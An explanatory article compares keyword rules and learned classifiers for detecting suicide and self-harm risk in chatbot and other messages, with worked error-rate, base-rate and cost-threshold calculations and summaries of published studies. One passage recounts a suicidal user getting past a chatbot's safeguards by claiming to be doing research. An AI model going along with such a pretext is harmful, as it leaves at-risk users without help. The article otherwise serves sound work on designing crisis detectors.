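# Keyword rules and learned classifiers for detecting crisis and harm in conversation: accuracy against auditability

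## How keyword rules and learned classifiers decide that a message signals risk

Crisis detection is the automatic screening of what people type for signs that someone may be in danger from themselves or others. Chatbots, crisis lines and school monitoring tools use it. The detector is the component that decides whether a message signals risk, and a decision that it does is called a flag. In a chatbot, the detector is separate from the part that writes the reply.

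There are two broad ways to build a detector. In a rule-based detector, people write the conditions themselves, such as a list of keywords or an if-then rule. A learned detector decides using numerical parameters that a computer has fitted to data. It can be anything from a table of word weights to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Outsiders can read and check a list of rules, but a learned detector can respond to wording that nobody thought to list. Most of the argument over the two approaches is about how much of that ability to check the rules is worth giving up to detect unlisted wording.

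### What counts as risk, and what a flag sets off

Detectors differ in which risks they look for. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter from the health technology company Verily that covers eight kinds of crisis: abuse, neglect, eating-disorder behaviour, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse and violence toward others. Many detectors cover only suicide and self-harm, which are themselves distinct because people can injure themselves without wanting to die. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, separates explicit statements of suicidal thoughts from implicit signs. Someone who writes about being a burden on others, or about no longer belonging anywhere, may be at risk without mentioning death.

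Risk also varies in severity, so a detector that outputs only yes or no needs a cutoff between levels. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) sorts posts into four levels based on a scale that clinicians use to rate suicide risk. "Indicator" covers posts that mention suicide with no sign of personal risk, such as worry about a friend. "Ideation" covers hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a plan. "Behavior" covers active suicidal thoughts with signs of planning or urgency. "Attempt" covers a past or imminent attempt, including posts in which the writer says goodbye.

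A detector usually sits between the user and the chatbot. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) calls this an input filter. If the detector classifies a message as unsafe, the user gets a standard refusal; otherwise the message goes to the chatbot model. Some detectors also check the chatbot's replies, as Meta's Llama Guard classifier does, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). A detector can also run alongside the chatbot without blocking anything. Deshpande and Warren's *Self-Harm Detection for Mental Health Chatbots* (2021) proposes placing one next to the component that works out what the user is asking for. If the detector flagged a message, the chatbot would leave its normal routine and ask clarifying questions or refer the user to a helpline.

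The acceptable error rate depends on what a flag does, because a mistaken call to a parent or the police is more serious than an unnecessary banner. On Claude.ai, a flag produces a banner with helpline details. OpenAI has re-routed sensitive conversations to models that it considers safer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a longer process for adults who have named a friend or relative in advance. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the situation, and if they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message with no transcript. Threats against other people can be referred to the police. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an August 2025 statement in which OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the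 police, to respect users' privacy.

California law requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to publish the details of their protocol (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). The law does not specify how operators should recognise these users. A bill analysis from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a proposed definition of a credible crisis expression that would rest on "contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone".

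### How written rules work

The simplest rule flags a message if it contains an exact phrase, such as "kill myself". The computer compares strings of characters, so it misses "killing myself" unless someone adds that phrase too. Text patterns allow looser matches. Fernandes, Dutta and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Suicide Ideation and Suicidal Attempts in a Psychiatric Clinical Research Database*, searched psychiatric notes for "suicid* ideat*", where each asterisk stands for any run of letters. This single pattern matches "suicidal ideation", "suicide ideation" and several other variants.

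A keyword match shows only that the words are present. "Denies suicidal ideation" matches a rule for "suicidal ideation", so a negation rule checks for words such as "no", "not" or "denies" within a set distance of the match and cancels the match if it finds one. Other rules check whose risk the text describes. In *Predictive structured–unstructured interactions in EHR models*, researchers searched more than 120 million clinical notes using a lexicon, a curated list of words and phrases, with 1,273 entries. A rule-based program called ConText then tagged mentions as negated, as family history, or as negated family history.

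In chat, the counterpart of the family-history tag is a first-person rule, which counts a match only if "I" or "myself" appears near it. The rule would skip "My brother says he's suicidal." That is correct if the flag is meant to find writers who are themselves at risk, but not if it is meant to offer support, because the writer may well need a helpline number.

A weighted lexicon assigns each entry a number of points. The program adds up the points for every entry it finds in a message and flags the message if the total reaches a cut-off. Several weak cues can therefore trigger a flag together when none would alone. But weak cues are also common among people who are not suicidal, so someone has to decide how many points they deserve. *Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression* notes that "I", "me" and negative emotion words are typical of the language of both suicidal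 people and people prone to depression.

### Counting the errors

Fernandes and colleagues checked their rules by hand against 500 mentions of suicidal ideation in the notes. Their counts give all the standard measures.

| | Patient had suicidal thoughts | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rules flagged the mention | 265 | 24 |
| Rules did not flag it | 37 | 174 |

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 265 of 302 (about 88%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 265 of 289 (about 92%). Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the detector does not flag, here 174 of 198 (about 88%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.90 here. It is high only when both precision and recall are high.

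All 500 mentions already contained the phrase, so the bare pattern, with no further rules, would have flagged all of them, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 60%. The added rules raised precision by about 31 points but missed 37 cases. Recall was measured only on notes that use the standard term, so it leaves out cases described in other words. Such cases are more common in chatbot conversations, because clinicians mostly write "suicidal ideation" and people typing to a chatbot mostly don't.

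Precision has a further peculiarity: it falls as true cases become rarer, even if recall and specificity stay the same.

A classifier can also have high specificity but low recall. Nelson and colleagues ran OpenAI's general moderation model on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. It raised one false alarm but missed 523 of the 900 crises, which gives a specificity of 0.999 and a recall of 0.42. Verily's filter raised seven false alarms and missed nine crises. That result likely overstates the filter's accuracy, because Verily's staff built both the filter and the messages, and about 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright.

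### How learned detectors work

A learned detector normally gives each message a score and flags those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. Krishnan and colleagues divided the self-harm scores from OpenAI's moderation service, which run from 0 to 1, into their four severity levels at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70. They chose these cutoffs by looking at the distribution of scores. The scores for neighbouring levels overlapped so much that no cutoff could have separated them cleanly.

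The oldest common design is the word-count model, which represents each message as a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. A popular scheme, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the message by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of messages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. Words that appear in nearly every message, such as "the", get a value near zero. Logistic regression then multiplies each word's value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels people gave to example messages as closely as possible. The trained model is much like a weighted lexicon with weights learned from data.

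Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, keep the word order that such a model mostly discards. A transformer represents each word as a long list of numbers and adjusts that list according to the surrounding words, so "kill" has one representation in "kill myself" and another in "kill the lights". Developers first train the network on a large amount of general text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled examples for the specific task. Llama Guard began as a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, a general language model with about seven billion parameters.

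Another option, which takes less computation, is to leave the large network unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output. The developer runs each message through the network and averages the word representations into a single list of numbers, called an embedding, which the classifier takes as input. Krishnan and colleagues did this with logistic regression and MentalBERT, a transformer trained on Reddit posts about mental health. The classifier's weights apply to positions in the embedding, which have no plain meaning, instead of to words.

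A trained detector's accuracy depends a lot on the harmless examples in its training data. Deshpande and Warren first trained theirs to distinguish posts on a suicide-support forum from posts about football and video games. When they tested it on posts about domestic violence, it wrongly flagged many that were full of distress but gave no sign of self-harm. The training data had contained almost no distressed but harmless posts, so it gave the model little basis for separating distress from risk. The researchers then added domestic violence posts to the training set.

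An LLM judge needs no labelled examples. The developer writes a prompt that defines the categories, adds the message, and asks a general-purpose model which category fits. In the study by Krishnan and colleagues, a psychiatrist wrote the definitions, and the models answered with a single letter. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached a macro F1 of 0.562, which is the average of the F1 values for the four categories. Logistic regression on word counts reached 0.400. On plain accuracy, the word-count model ranked second of all the methods, with 57% of posts correct against 59% for the top method, even though it never chose "Ideation", the smallest category. Accuracy can therefore hide a detector's failure to identify a whole category of people. The comparison favours the LLM judge somewhat, because the same psychiatrist wrote the prompt and labelled all 516 posts.

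### Four messages, two detectors

A small invented example shows where the two approaches part. The rule set has four rules:

1. "Kill myself", "end my life" or "suicid*" earns 3 points.
2. Those points count only if the sentence contains "I" or "myself".
3. "Not", "don't" or "never" up to four words before the phrase cancels them.
4. "Tonight", "tired" and "hopeless" earn 1 point each.

A total of 3 or more produces a flag.

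The learned scorer is a simplified word-count model with invented weights. It starts from a constant of −2.5 and adds 3.5 for "kill myself", 1.2 for "gone", 0.9 for "look after", 0.8 for "tonight", 0.6 for "tired" and 0.5 for "everything". It subtracts 1.6 for "lol", 0.9 for "lose" and 0.2 for "don't". Other words do not affect the score, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Message | Rule set | Learned scorer |
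|---|---|---|
| "I want to kill myself tonight." | Phrase 3, first person, no negation, "tonight" 1. Total 4: flag | −2.5 + 3.5 + 0.8 = 1.8. Score 0.86: flag |
| "If we lose again I'll kill myself lol" | Phrase 3, first person, no negation. Total 3: flag | −2.5 + 3.5 − 0.9 − 1.6 = −1.5. Score 0.18: no flag |
| "I don't want to kill myself, I'm just tired." | Phrase 3, first person, cancelled by "don't"; "tired" 1. Total 1: no flag | −2.5 + 3.5 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.4. Score 0.80: flag |
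| "Thank you for everything. Please look after my dog when I'm gone." | No phrase, no listed word. Total 0: no flag | −2.5 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.2 = 0.1. Score 0.52: flag |

Both detectors get the explicit statement right, but the rules wrongly flag the joke. Their author could subtract a point for "lol", and the joke would then drop to 2 and pass, but so would "I want to kill myself lol", which a person in real trouble might easily write. The learned scorer already has the same weakness and gives that message 0.35. An LLM judge can instead assess intent and figurative language separately. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) uses a prompt that asks for true-or-false answers on whether the text expresses suicidal intent and whether the language is metaphor or exaggeration.

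The results reverse for the negated statement, because the rule set has a rule for exactly this case, while the scorer gives "don't" only a small weight and doesn't connect it to the phrase. A transformer can learn that connection. It is less clear that the message should go unflagged. Saltz and Leibowicz recount how the writer Django Ellenhorn, who was actively suicidal at the time, got past a chatbot's safeguards by telling it that he was not suicidal and was only doing research. *Beyond the Flag* also includes emotional exhaustion in its definition of "Ideation", so "I'm just tired" could be a sign of it.

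The farewell contains nothing from the keyword list. The scorer narrowly flags it at 0.52, but would miss it with a threshold of 0.6. No threshold gets all four messages right, because any value high enough to clear the denial, which scores 0.80, also misses the farewell. The rule author could add "when I'm gone", but that would also flag people who need a dog-sitter for their holiday. The whole message could come from someone about to travel. The definitions in *Beyond the Flag* give an LLM judge a reason to treat it as serious, since they place saying goodbye at the highest level, but the judge would also need the rest of the conversation to tell a traveller from a suicidal person.

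### A message, a conversation, a person

A detector may judge a single message, a conversation, or everything it can find out about a person, and these are different tasks. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that a message can look harmless alone while a pattern across one long conversation, or several, is worrying. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one response, in which a model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger. The system keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious safety concern. A keyword rule could in principle run over a whole conversation too, but it would need another rule for how an earlier match changes the meaning of a new message.

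Research data sets differ in what their labels describe. Krishnan and colleagues point out that two well-known Reddit collections label users' risk based on many posts, whereas a moderation service scores one message at a time. Another collection grades how harmful the content is to readers rather than how much danger its author is in. Results from one kind of data need further testing before they can be applied to another.

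Judging a person is the hardest of the three. Saltz and Leibowicz note that past attempts and past self-harm are the strongest predictors of suicide, and most AI systems have no access to that history. Even clinicians, who do, cannot predict who will act. They quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide within a couple of years. A message detector with excellent recall therefore finds messages that an expert would call risky, but it does not predict deaths. *Beyond the Flag* says its own labels do not predict them either.

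### Both kinds are in use

Anthropic describes the detector behind Claude's helpline banner as "a small AI model" that scans active conversations, so it is a learned classifier. It flags possible suicidal thoughts and fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm. The Anthropic protocol on suicide and self-harm also includes users who want advice on helping someone else. A banner above a short story about suicide is therefore not necessarily an error. Measuring the detector's precision first requires deciding whether a true case is a user in danger or a user who might want the helpline number.

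Phrase triggers are also in use. In 2024 Futurism quoted an announcement from Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, about a pop-up "triggered when the user inputs certain phrases". OpenAI's statement on community safety says the company combines classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. The list covers harmful activity in general and does not match tools to particular harms. The blocklists that OpenAI (2025) had described the previous October came from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation and were used to find child sexual abuse material, so they are weak evidence that ChatGPT uses a word list to assess suicide risk.

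"Rule-based" and "learned" are best understood as two ends of a range. A lexicon whose weights come from data falls between them. An LLM judge is harder to place, because people write the definition in ordinary language and can revise it in a minute, but billions of fitted parameters determine whether a message meets it. Other systems split the work. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), an LLM answers fifteen factual questions about a message and the chatbot's reply, a text pattern checks whether the reply contains 988 or 911, and rules that two clinicians finalised turn those sixteen facts into a verdict.

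## What the rarity of crises does to any detector

Almost everything people type to a general-purpose chatbot is harmless. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week (1,500 per million) have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages (500 per million) contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, because the first counts people rather than messages and excludes implicit indicators. OpenAI warned that both could change significantly as its definitions and methods develop.

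The company concluded from this rarity that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### Precision at a given base rate

How many more depends on three numbers. Let *r* be the detector's recall, *s* its specificity and *b* the base rate, the share of all messages that are true cases. Out of *N* messages, *bN* are true cases, and the detector flags *r* × *bN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and it wrongly flags a share 1 − *s* of those. In the ratio of correct flags to all flags, *N* cancels:

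precision = *rb* / (*rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*))

In OpenAI's disease example, a test with 99% recall and 99% specificity has a precision of about 1%. It flags roughly 100 healthy people for every sick one.

Specificity matters so much because most messages are harmless. If 500 messages in a million are true cases, improving recall can add at most 500 correct flags, while each drop of 0.1 percentage points in specificity adds about 1,000 false ones.

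The same formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds before the flag, *b*/(1 − *b*), times the likelihood ratio, *r*/(1 − *s*), which is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a true case than a harmless one. Pollanen (2026) calculates in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* that for half its flags to be correct, a tool needs a ratio of 19 at a base rate of 5% and 99 at 1%. At OpenAI's 0.05%, the required ratio is 1,999. A detector with a recall of 0.90 would need a specificity above 0.9995 to reach it.

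Tools that predict what people will do have much lower ratios. Pollanen puts the ratio at about 2 to 6 for the tools that American courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial. The meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found ratios of 6 to 10 for algorithms that predict those outcomes. With those ratios, 0.06% to 0.10% of flags would be correct when predicting suicide over a year in the general population, but the same algorithm would be correct in 53% to 66% of flags when predicting repeat self-harm among people just discharged from hospital after self-harm, because the base rate is higher. Detecting risk in messages is easier, since the text may state the risk outright, and ratios in the hundreds are plausible.

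A test set in which half the messages are crises understates the share of flags that would be false where crises are rare. On the simulated messages from Nelson and colleagues, 99% of the flags from Verily's filter were correct. With the same recall and specificity, but only 500 true cases per million messages, about 6% would be correct.

Such tests are also too small to measure specificity precisely. In that study, the OpenAI moderation model raised one false alarm on 900 harmless messages, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 30 to 6,200 false alarms per million. But a random sample of 10,000 messages from real traffic would contain about five true cases, far too few to measure recall. OpenAI therefore also tests its models' replies on deliberately difficult examples, and cautions that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use.

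### A million messages

Suppose a million messages include 500 true crises. A written rule with a recall of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.999 catches 350 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms (0.001 × 999,500), so 26% of its flags are correct. A learned classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 catches 450 but raises about 10,000 false alarms, so 4.3% of its flags are correct.

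The classifier has a high likelihood ratio of 90. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) gives a medical example with the same ratio, in which a person who tests positive for a rare disease is still over 11 times more likely to be well than ill. The paper proposes a much smaller false positive rate as the remedy. Raising the classifier's recall to 1.00 would increase its precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%, whereas raising its specificity to 0.999 would increase it to 31%.

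If people review the flags at two minutes each, the rule's 1,350 flags take 45 hours and the classifier's 10,445 take about 348, so the classifier requires more staff.

False alarms also add up over one person's messages. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag from the rule and a 63% chance from the classifier, if errors occur at random. In practice they probably cluster, so a crime novelist or a nurse may set off the detector repeatedly while most people never do. An operator that acts on accounts rather than single messages therefore has to measure its errors per user.

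Rarity makes even the base rate hard to estimate. The classifier flags about 1% of messages, so counting its flags would overstate the number of true cases about twentyfold. Subtracting the expected false alarms corrects for this, but only if the specificity is known almost exactly. If it were 0.9905 instead of 0.99, there would be about 500 fewer false alarms, which is as many as there are true cases. This is one reason to treat any prevalence figure based on a detector as rough.

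### Flag if either fires, or only if both do

An operator with both detectors could flag a message if either one fires, which favours recall, or only if both do, which favours precision. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give formulas for two tests with independent errors. Independence here means that, among true cases, a miss by one detector makes a miss by the other no more likely, and that the same holds for false alarms among harmless messages. With recalls *r*₁ and *r*₂ and specificities *s*₁ and *s*₂:

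- **Either:** recall = *r*₁ + *r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₂, and specificity = *s*₁*s*₂.
- **Both:** recall = *r*₁*r*₂, and specificity = *s*₁ + *s*₂ − *s*₁*s*₂.

For the rule and the classifier, "either" gives a recall of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.98901. "Both" gives 0.63 and 0.99999.

| Detector, per million messages | True cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 350 | 1,000 | 26% |
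| Classifier alone | 450 | 9,995 | 4.3% |
| Either, independent errors | 485 | 10,985 | 4.2% |
| Both, independent errors | 315 | 10 | 97% |
| Both, classifier repeats a third of the rule's false alarms | 315 | 333 | 49% |

Ten false alarms in a million is unrealistically low. The calculation assumes that the classifier flags 1% of the harmless messages that the rule flags, the same rate as for harmless messages in general. But many of the rule's false alarms are jokes and song lyrics containing phrases such as "kill myself", which a classifier is likely to score highly too. If the classifier flags a third of these false alarms, 333 remain, even though the correlation between the two detectors' false alarms is only about 0.1. If it flags all of them, the second check removes none.

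The rule and the classifier also miss some of the same cases. The "either" figure assumes that the classifier catches 135 of the 150 true cases that the rule misses. These cases contain no listed phrase (an indirect farewell, for example) and may well be harder for the classifier too. If it catches only 100 of them, the two together find 450 cases, the same number as the classifier alone.

Medicine has measured examples of this. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (Hudak, Welton and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome, a short thigh bone and a short upper-arm bone. Flagging on either sign would have a recall of 0.58 if the signs were independent, but the estimate fell to 0.41 after allowing for their overlap. Flagging only when both were present had an estimated false positive rate of 2.6%, compared with 0.4% under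 independence. The paper also examined a symptom checklist and a rapid antigen test for a throat infection, which overlapped only weakly, and there the formulas that assume independence were nearly right. The two bone measurements are closely related, while the checklist and the antigen test draw on different evidence. By analogy, a keyword list should gain more from a partner that uses the rest of the conversation than from one that mostly responds to the same words.

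Repeating a test on the same person may catch no additional cases. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses data on a stool test for bowel cancer. If the errors in the two rounds of testing had been independent, the second test would have raised recall from 0.90 to 0.99. Recall stayed at 0.90 because the second test missed the same cancer as the first, and specificity fell from 0.90 to 0.86. The data included only ten cancers, so the recall figure is very uncertain. Counting the overlaps between two detectors requires running both on the same labelled messages, because the overlaps can't be calculated from separate accuracy figures.

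If a flag requires both detectors to agree, running them in sequence gives the same accuracy with less computing, because the second needs to check only the messages the first flagged. With the rule first, an expensive LLM judge would process about 1,350 of the million messages, but it could not recover the 150 true cases the rule missed.

### How likely the risk must be before a flag is worth it

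The costs of the two kinds of error determine how probable the risk has to be before a flag makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a message is a true case, *C*_FP the cost of a false positive (an unnecessary flag) and *C*_FN the cost of a false negative (a missed case). Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple version. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when the second exceeds the first, which rearranges to:

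*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the general form and points out that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, not just money. Acting on the less likely possibility can also be right, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate from a threshold how harmful someone considers a miss relative to a false alarm. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is therefore treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

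Suppose that failing to show a helpline banner to someone who needs it is 200 times as bad as showing one to someone who does not. The threshold is then 1/201, or about 0.5%, and an average flag from either detector in the example is much more likely than that to be correct. For a police visit, *C*_FP includes the fright, the loss of privacy and the chance that the visit goes badly. If failing to send a needed visit is only twice as bad as sending an unneeded one, the threshold is 1/3. Neither detector's average flag reaches that, and "both" reaches it only if the detectors' false alarms do not overlap too much. Also, many people who express suicidal thoughts are in no immediate danger, so the base rate for a justified police visit is lower than 500 per million and the evidence has to be stronger still.

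These weights are invented, but health economists have estimated real ones for suicide prediction in American primary care. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* reports the precision at which acting on a prediction of a suicide attempt becomes cost-effective, given a specificity of 95%. That threshold was 0.8% for safety planning with a telephone call and 1.7% for cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources. So a detector's flags can be worth acting on even when more than 98 in 100 are false. The same article warns of "alarm fatigue" among clinicians who see too many false alarms, a problem that grows with the number of flags.

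OpenAI's trusted-contact alerts are a stronger response than a banner but a milder one than a police visit. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting the feature up may be challenging for someone in crisis. If a user has not named a contact, the alerts cannot help, whatever threshold the detector uses.

Human review lets an operator flag conversations at a low threshold but act on them at a higher one. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team reviews conversations about planned harm to others before any referral to the police, and can also ban accounts. A false alarm at the first stage uses a reviewer's time and reduces the user's privacy, but it can lead to a more serious response only if it passes review.

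All of this requires *p* to be a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Suppose developers train a classifier on data in which half the messages are true cases, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. Elkan gives the correction for a new base rate, assuming that true cases and harmless messages each look the same as before. At 500 true cases per million messages, a score of 0.90 then means a probability of about 0.45%, just short of the threshold for the banner. The threshold for the police visit corresponds to a score of 0.999.

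Correcting the scores this way makes it possible to set a sensible threshold, but it does not make the detector better at telling true cases from harmless ones. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps messages in the same order leaves the same likelihood ratios available, so better separation requires better evidence or a better model. A simple keyword rule outputs only yes or no, so there is no score to correct, and its author has to write a stricter rule for each more serious response.

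### Comparing detectors at the same number of alarms

The classifier in the example has higher recall and the rule has higher precision, but the classifier raises nearly eight times as many alarms, so these figures don't show which is better at recognising risk. A fairer test is to raise the classifier's threshold until it flags 1,350 messages, as the rule does. The classifier is better at that workload if more than 350 of those messages are true cases, and worse if fewer are. The invented figures are compatible with either result.

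Plain accuracy is no substitute, because a detector that never flags anything is 99.95% accurate at this base rate, compared with 99.89% for the rule and 99.00% for the classifier. Accuracy also weights false positives and false negatives equally, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows. Yet it was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three 2024 research conferences the paper surveyed.

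Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that share a fixed budget from decisions that an operator can make one by one. A review team that can read 1,350 conversations a day has a fixed budget, so the right measure is recall at 1,350 flags. Banners have no such limit, so an operator can score a detector by taking its true alarms and subtracting its false alarms, divided by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the rule scores 350 − 1,000/200 = 345 and the classifier scores 450 − 9,995/200 = 400, so the classifier is better. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, the rule scores 300 and the classifier about −50, which is worse than having no detector. The two score the same at a ratio of about 90, because the classifier's 100 extra catches come with about 9,000 extra false alarms.

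The detectors also need to be tested on the same population, with the same definition of a true case. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* reports results for the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk. That group included 41% of those who died by suicide within 7 days of discharge and 45% of those who did so within 180 days, so recall was similar. Precision was 0.19% for the shorter period and 1.63% for the longer one, mostly because more people die by suicide in six months than in a week.

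## Controlled tests on labelled messages

Published tests rarely compare a written rule list with a large language model on the same labelled messages. The closest comparison is *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026), which used text that teenagers typed on their own phones.

### A word list against a language model

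The participants had installed an app that recorded what they typed in every application, including private messages and web searches. Trained staff read 171,468 entries from 22 adolescents aged 13 to 18, most of them at high risk of suicide, and marked 749 entries (0.44%) as suicide-related. Two people read every entry, and a third settled their disagreements.

The rule-based detector was a youth lexicon that the researchers adapted from lists made for crisis lines and online therapy. They added slang such as "kms", short for "kill myself", and narrowed rules that raised too many false alarms. "Hang" became "hang mys*" because teenagers often write "hang out". "Pill" counted only if a word such as "die" appeared with it. The learned detector was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. Its prompt contained a shortened version of the staff's coding manual and eight labelled examples.

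Both detectors had a recall of 0.86, so each found about 644 of the 749 entries. Precision was 0.57 for the lexicon and 0.36 for GPT-4o mini. These figures imply roughly 490 false alarms for the lexicon and 1,150 for GPT-4o mini. The lexicon's higher precision can't be the result of a stricter cut-off, which would have lowered its recall.

The lexicon and the model differed little in specificity, at about 0.997 and 0.993, but their likelihood ratios were about 300 and 130. If both kept those ratios at the base rate OpenAI reports for ChatGPT messages, 0.05%, about 13% of the lexicon's flags and about 6% of the model's would be correct. This is only a rough guide to how either would perform on chatbot conversations, which differ a lot from teenagers' phone entries.

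Two features of the test favoured the lexicon. First, staff marked any suicide-related language as a true case, including jokes and references to films and celebrity deaths, and never marked an entry on the strength of its context alone. The task was therefore close to detecting mentions of suicide, which is what a word list does best. Second, the researchers had refined the lexicon on 12,000 other entries from one of the two groups of teenagers in the test, while GPT-4o mini received only its prompt.

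The result also depends on the lexicon. Bloom and colleagues ran two existing lexicons on the same entries. Neither was written for teenagers' phone messages, and both did worse than GPT-4o mini.

The youth lexicon's F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.40 in a group of 30 younger participants, aged 8 to 16, fewer of whom were having suicidal thoughts at the time. Only 34 of their 54,221 entries (0.06%) were suicide-related, and that rarity alone could explain the drop. At that rate, the same recall and specificity as before would have given an F1 of about 0.27. So there is no sign that the rules fit younger children's language worse, although 34 cases are too few to rule it out. The researchers could not run GPT-4o mini on these entries because the staff who held the data had no access to a version that met US health-privacy rules.

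### What the flagged entries contained

Bloom and colleagues then ran the lexicon over all 2.14 million entries from one group of teenagers. It flagged 8,247, and staff read every one. They judged 4,399 (53%) to be suicide-related, in line with the first test. But only an estimated 14.5% of these expressed the writer's own serious, current suicidal thoughts or behaviour. About 20% were jokes or exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms". Others were about a friend in trouble, an insult somebody had sent, a past suicidal episode or a television series.

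Multiplying the two percentages gives roughly 8% of all flags, though the product is approximate because the 14.5% is a modelled average across participants. The rules' precision on these entries is therefore 53% under one definition of a true case and about 8% under another.

The researchers next tried GPT-4o mini as a second stage. They gave it each flagged entry, along with up to 100 others that the same person had typed within an hour of it, and asked whether the flagged entry showed serious, current, first-person risk. The model picked out 65% of the entries that staff had put in that category, and 34% of its picks were correct, compared with about 8% of the flagged entries before this stage. But it discarded about a third of the serious entries, which is a heavy loss if nobody reviews them.

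The filtered flags were more closely associated with risk. With the lexicon alone, the odds of a flag were 1.33 times as high for entries from teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour as for entries from the others. Adding the second stage raised this ratio to 2.70. In another group of teenagers, it rose from 1.35 to 2.38. The jokes help to explain this, because teenagers with and without such a history made them about equally often. These figures concern lifetime history, though, and Bloom and colleagues stress that nobody yet knows which kinds of suicidal language, if any, predict an attempt in the next few days.

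GPT-4o mini was therefore worse than the word list at finding mentions of suicide, but it was still of some use in interpreting them. A list has no practical way to distinguish "missed the bus kms" from "thinking about kms", though the model often got this wrong too.

Researchers studying Twitter had run into the same problem years earlier. For *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter* (Burnap, Colombo and colleagues, 2017), the team looked for phrases that were common in suicidal posts on forums and blogs but rare in other posts. Two suicide researchers narrowed these to 62, such as "don't want to exist" and "kill myself", and the team used them to collect tweets for six weeks in 2014. Workers on a crowdsourcing site then labelled a sample, about 80% of which came from the phrase search and the rest from a search for the names of people who had recently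 died by suicide. Only 13% of the sampled tweets showed possible suicidal intent, while 30% were flippant. Even if every tweet with possible intent came from the phrase search, only about one in six of its matches in the sample was a true case.

Burnap and colleagues then gave the 62 phrases to a learned classifier as inputs, along with word counts, emotional vocabulary and looser text patterns, one of which matched both "end it all" and "end my life". A phrase match therefore counted as evidence but no longer decided the classification by itself. For suicidal intent, the best classifier had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.74. It missed 20 of the 78 true cases and labelled 15 of those 20 as flippant. The recall figure also leaves out people who used none of the phrases, because the search would rarely have collected their tweets.

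### Larger models, and the value of labelled examples

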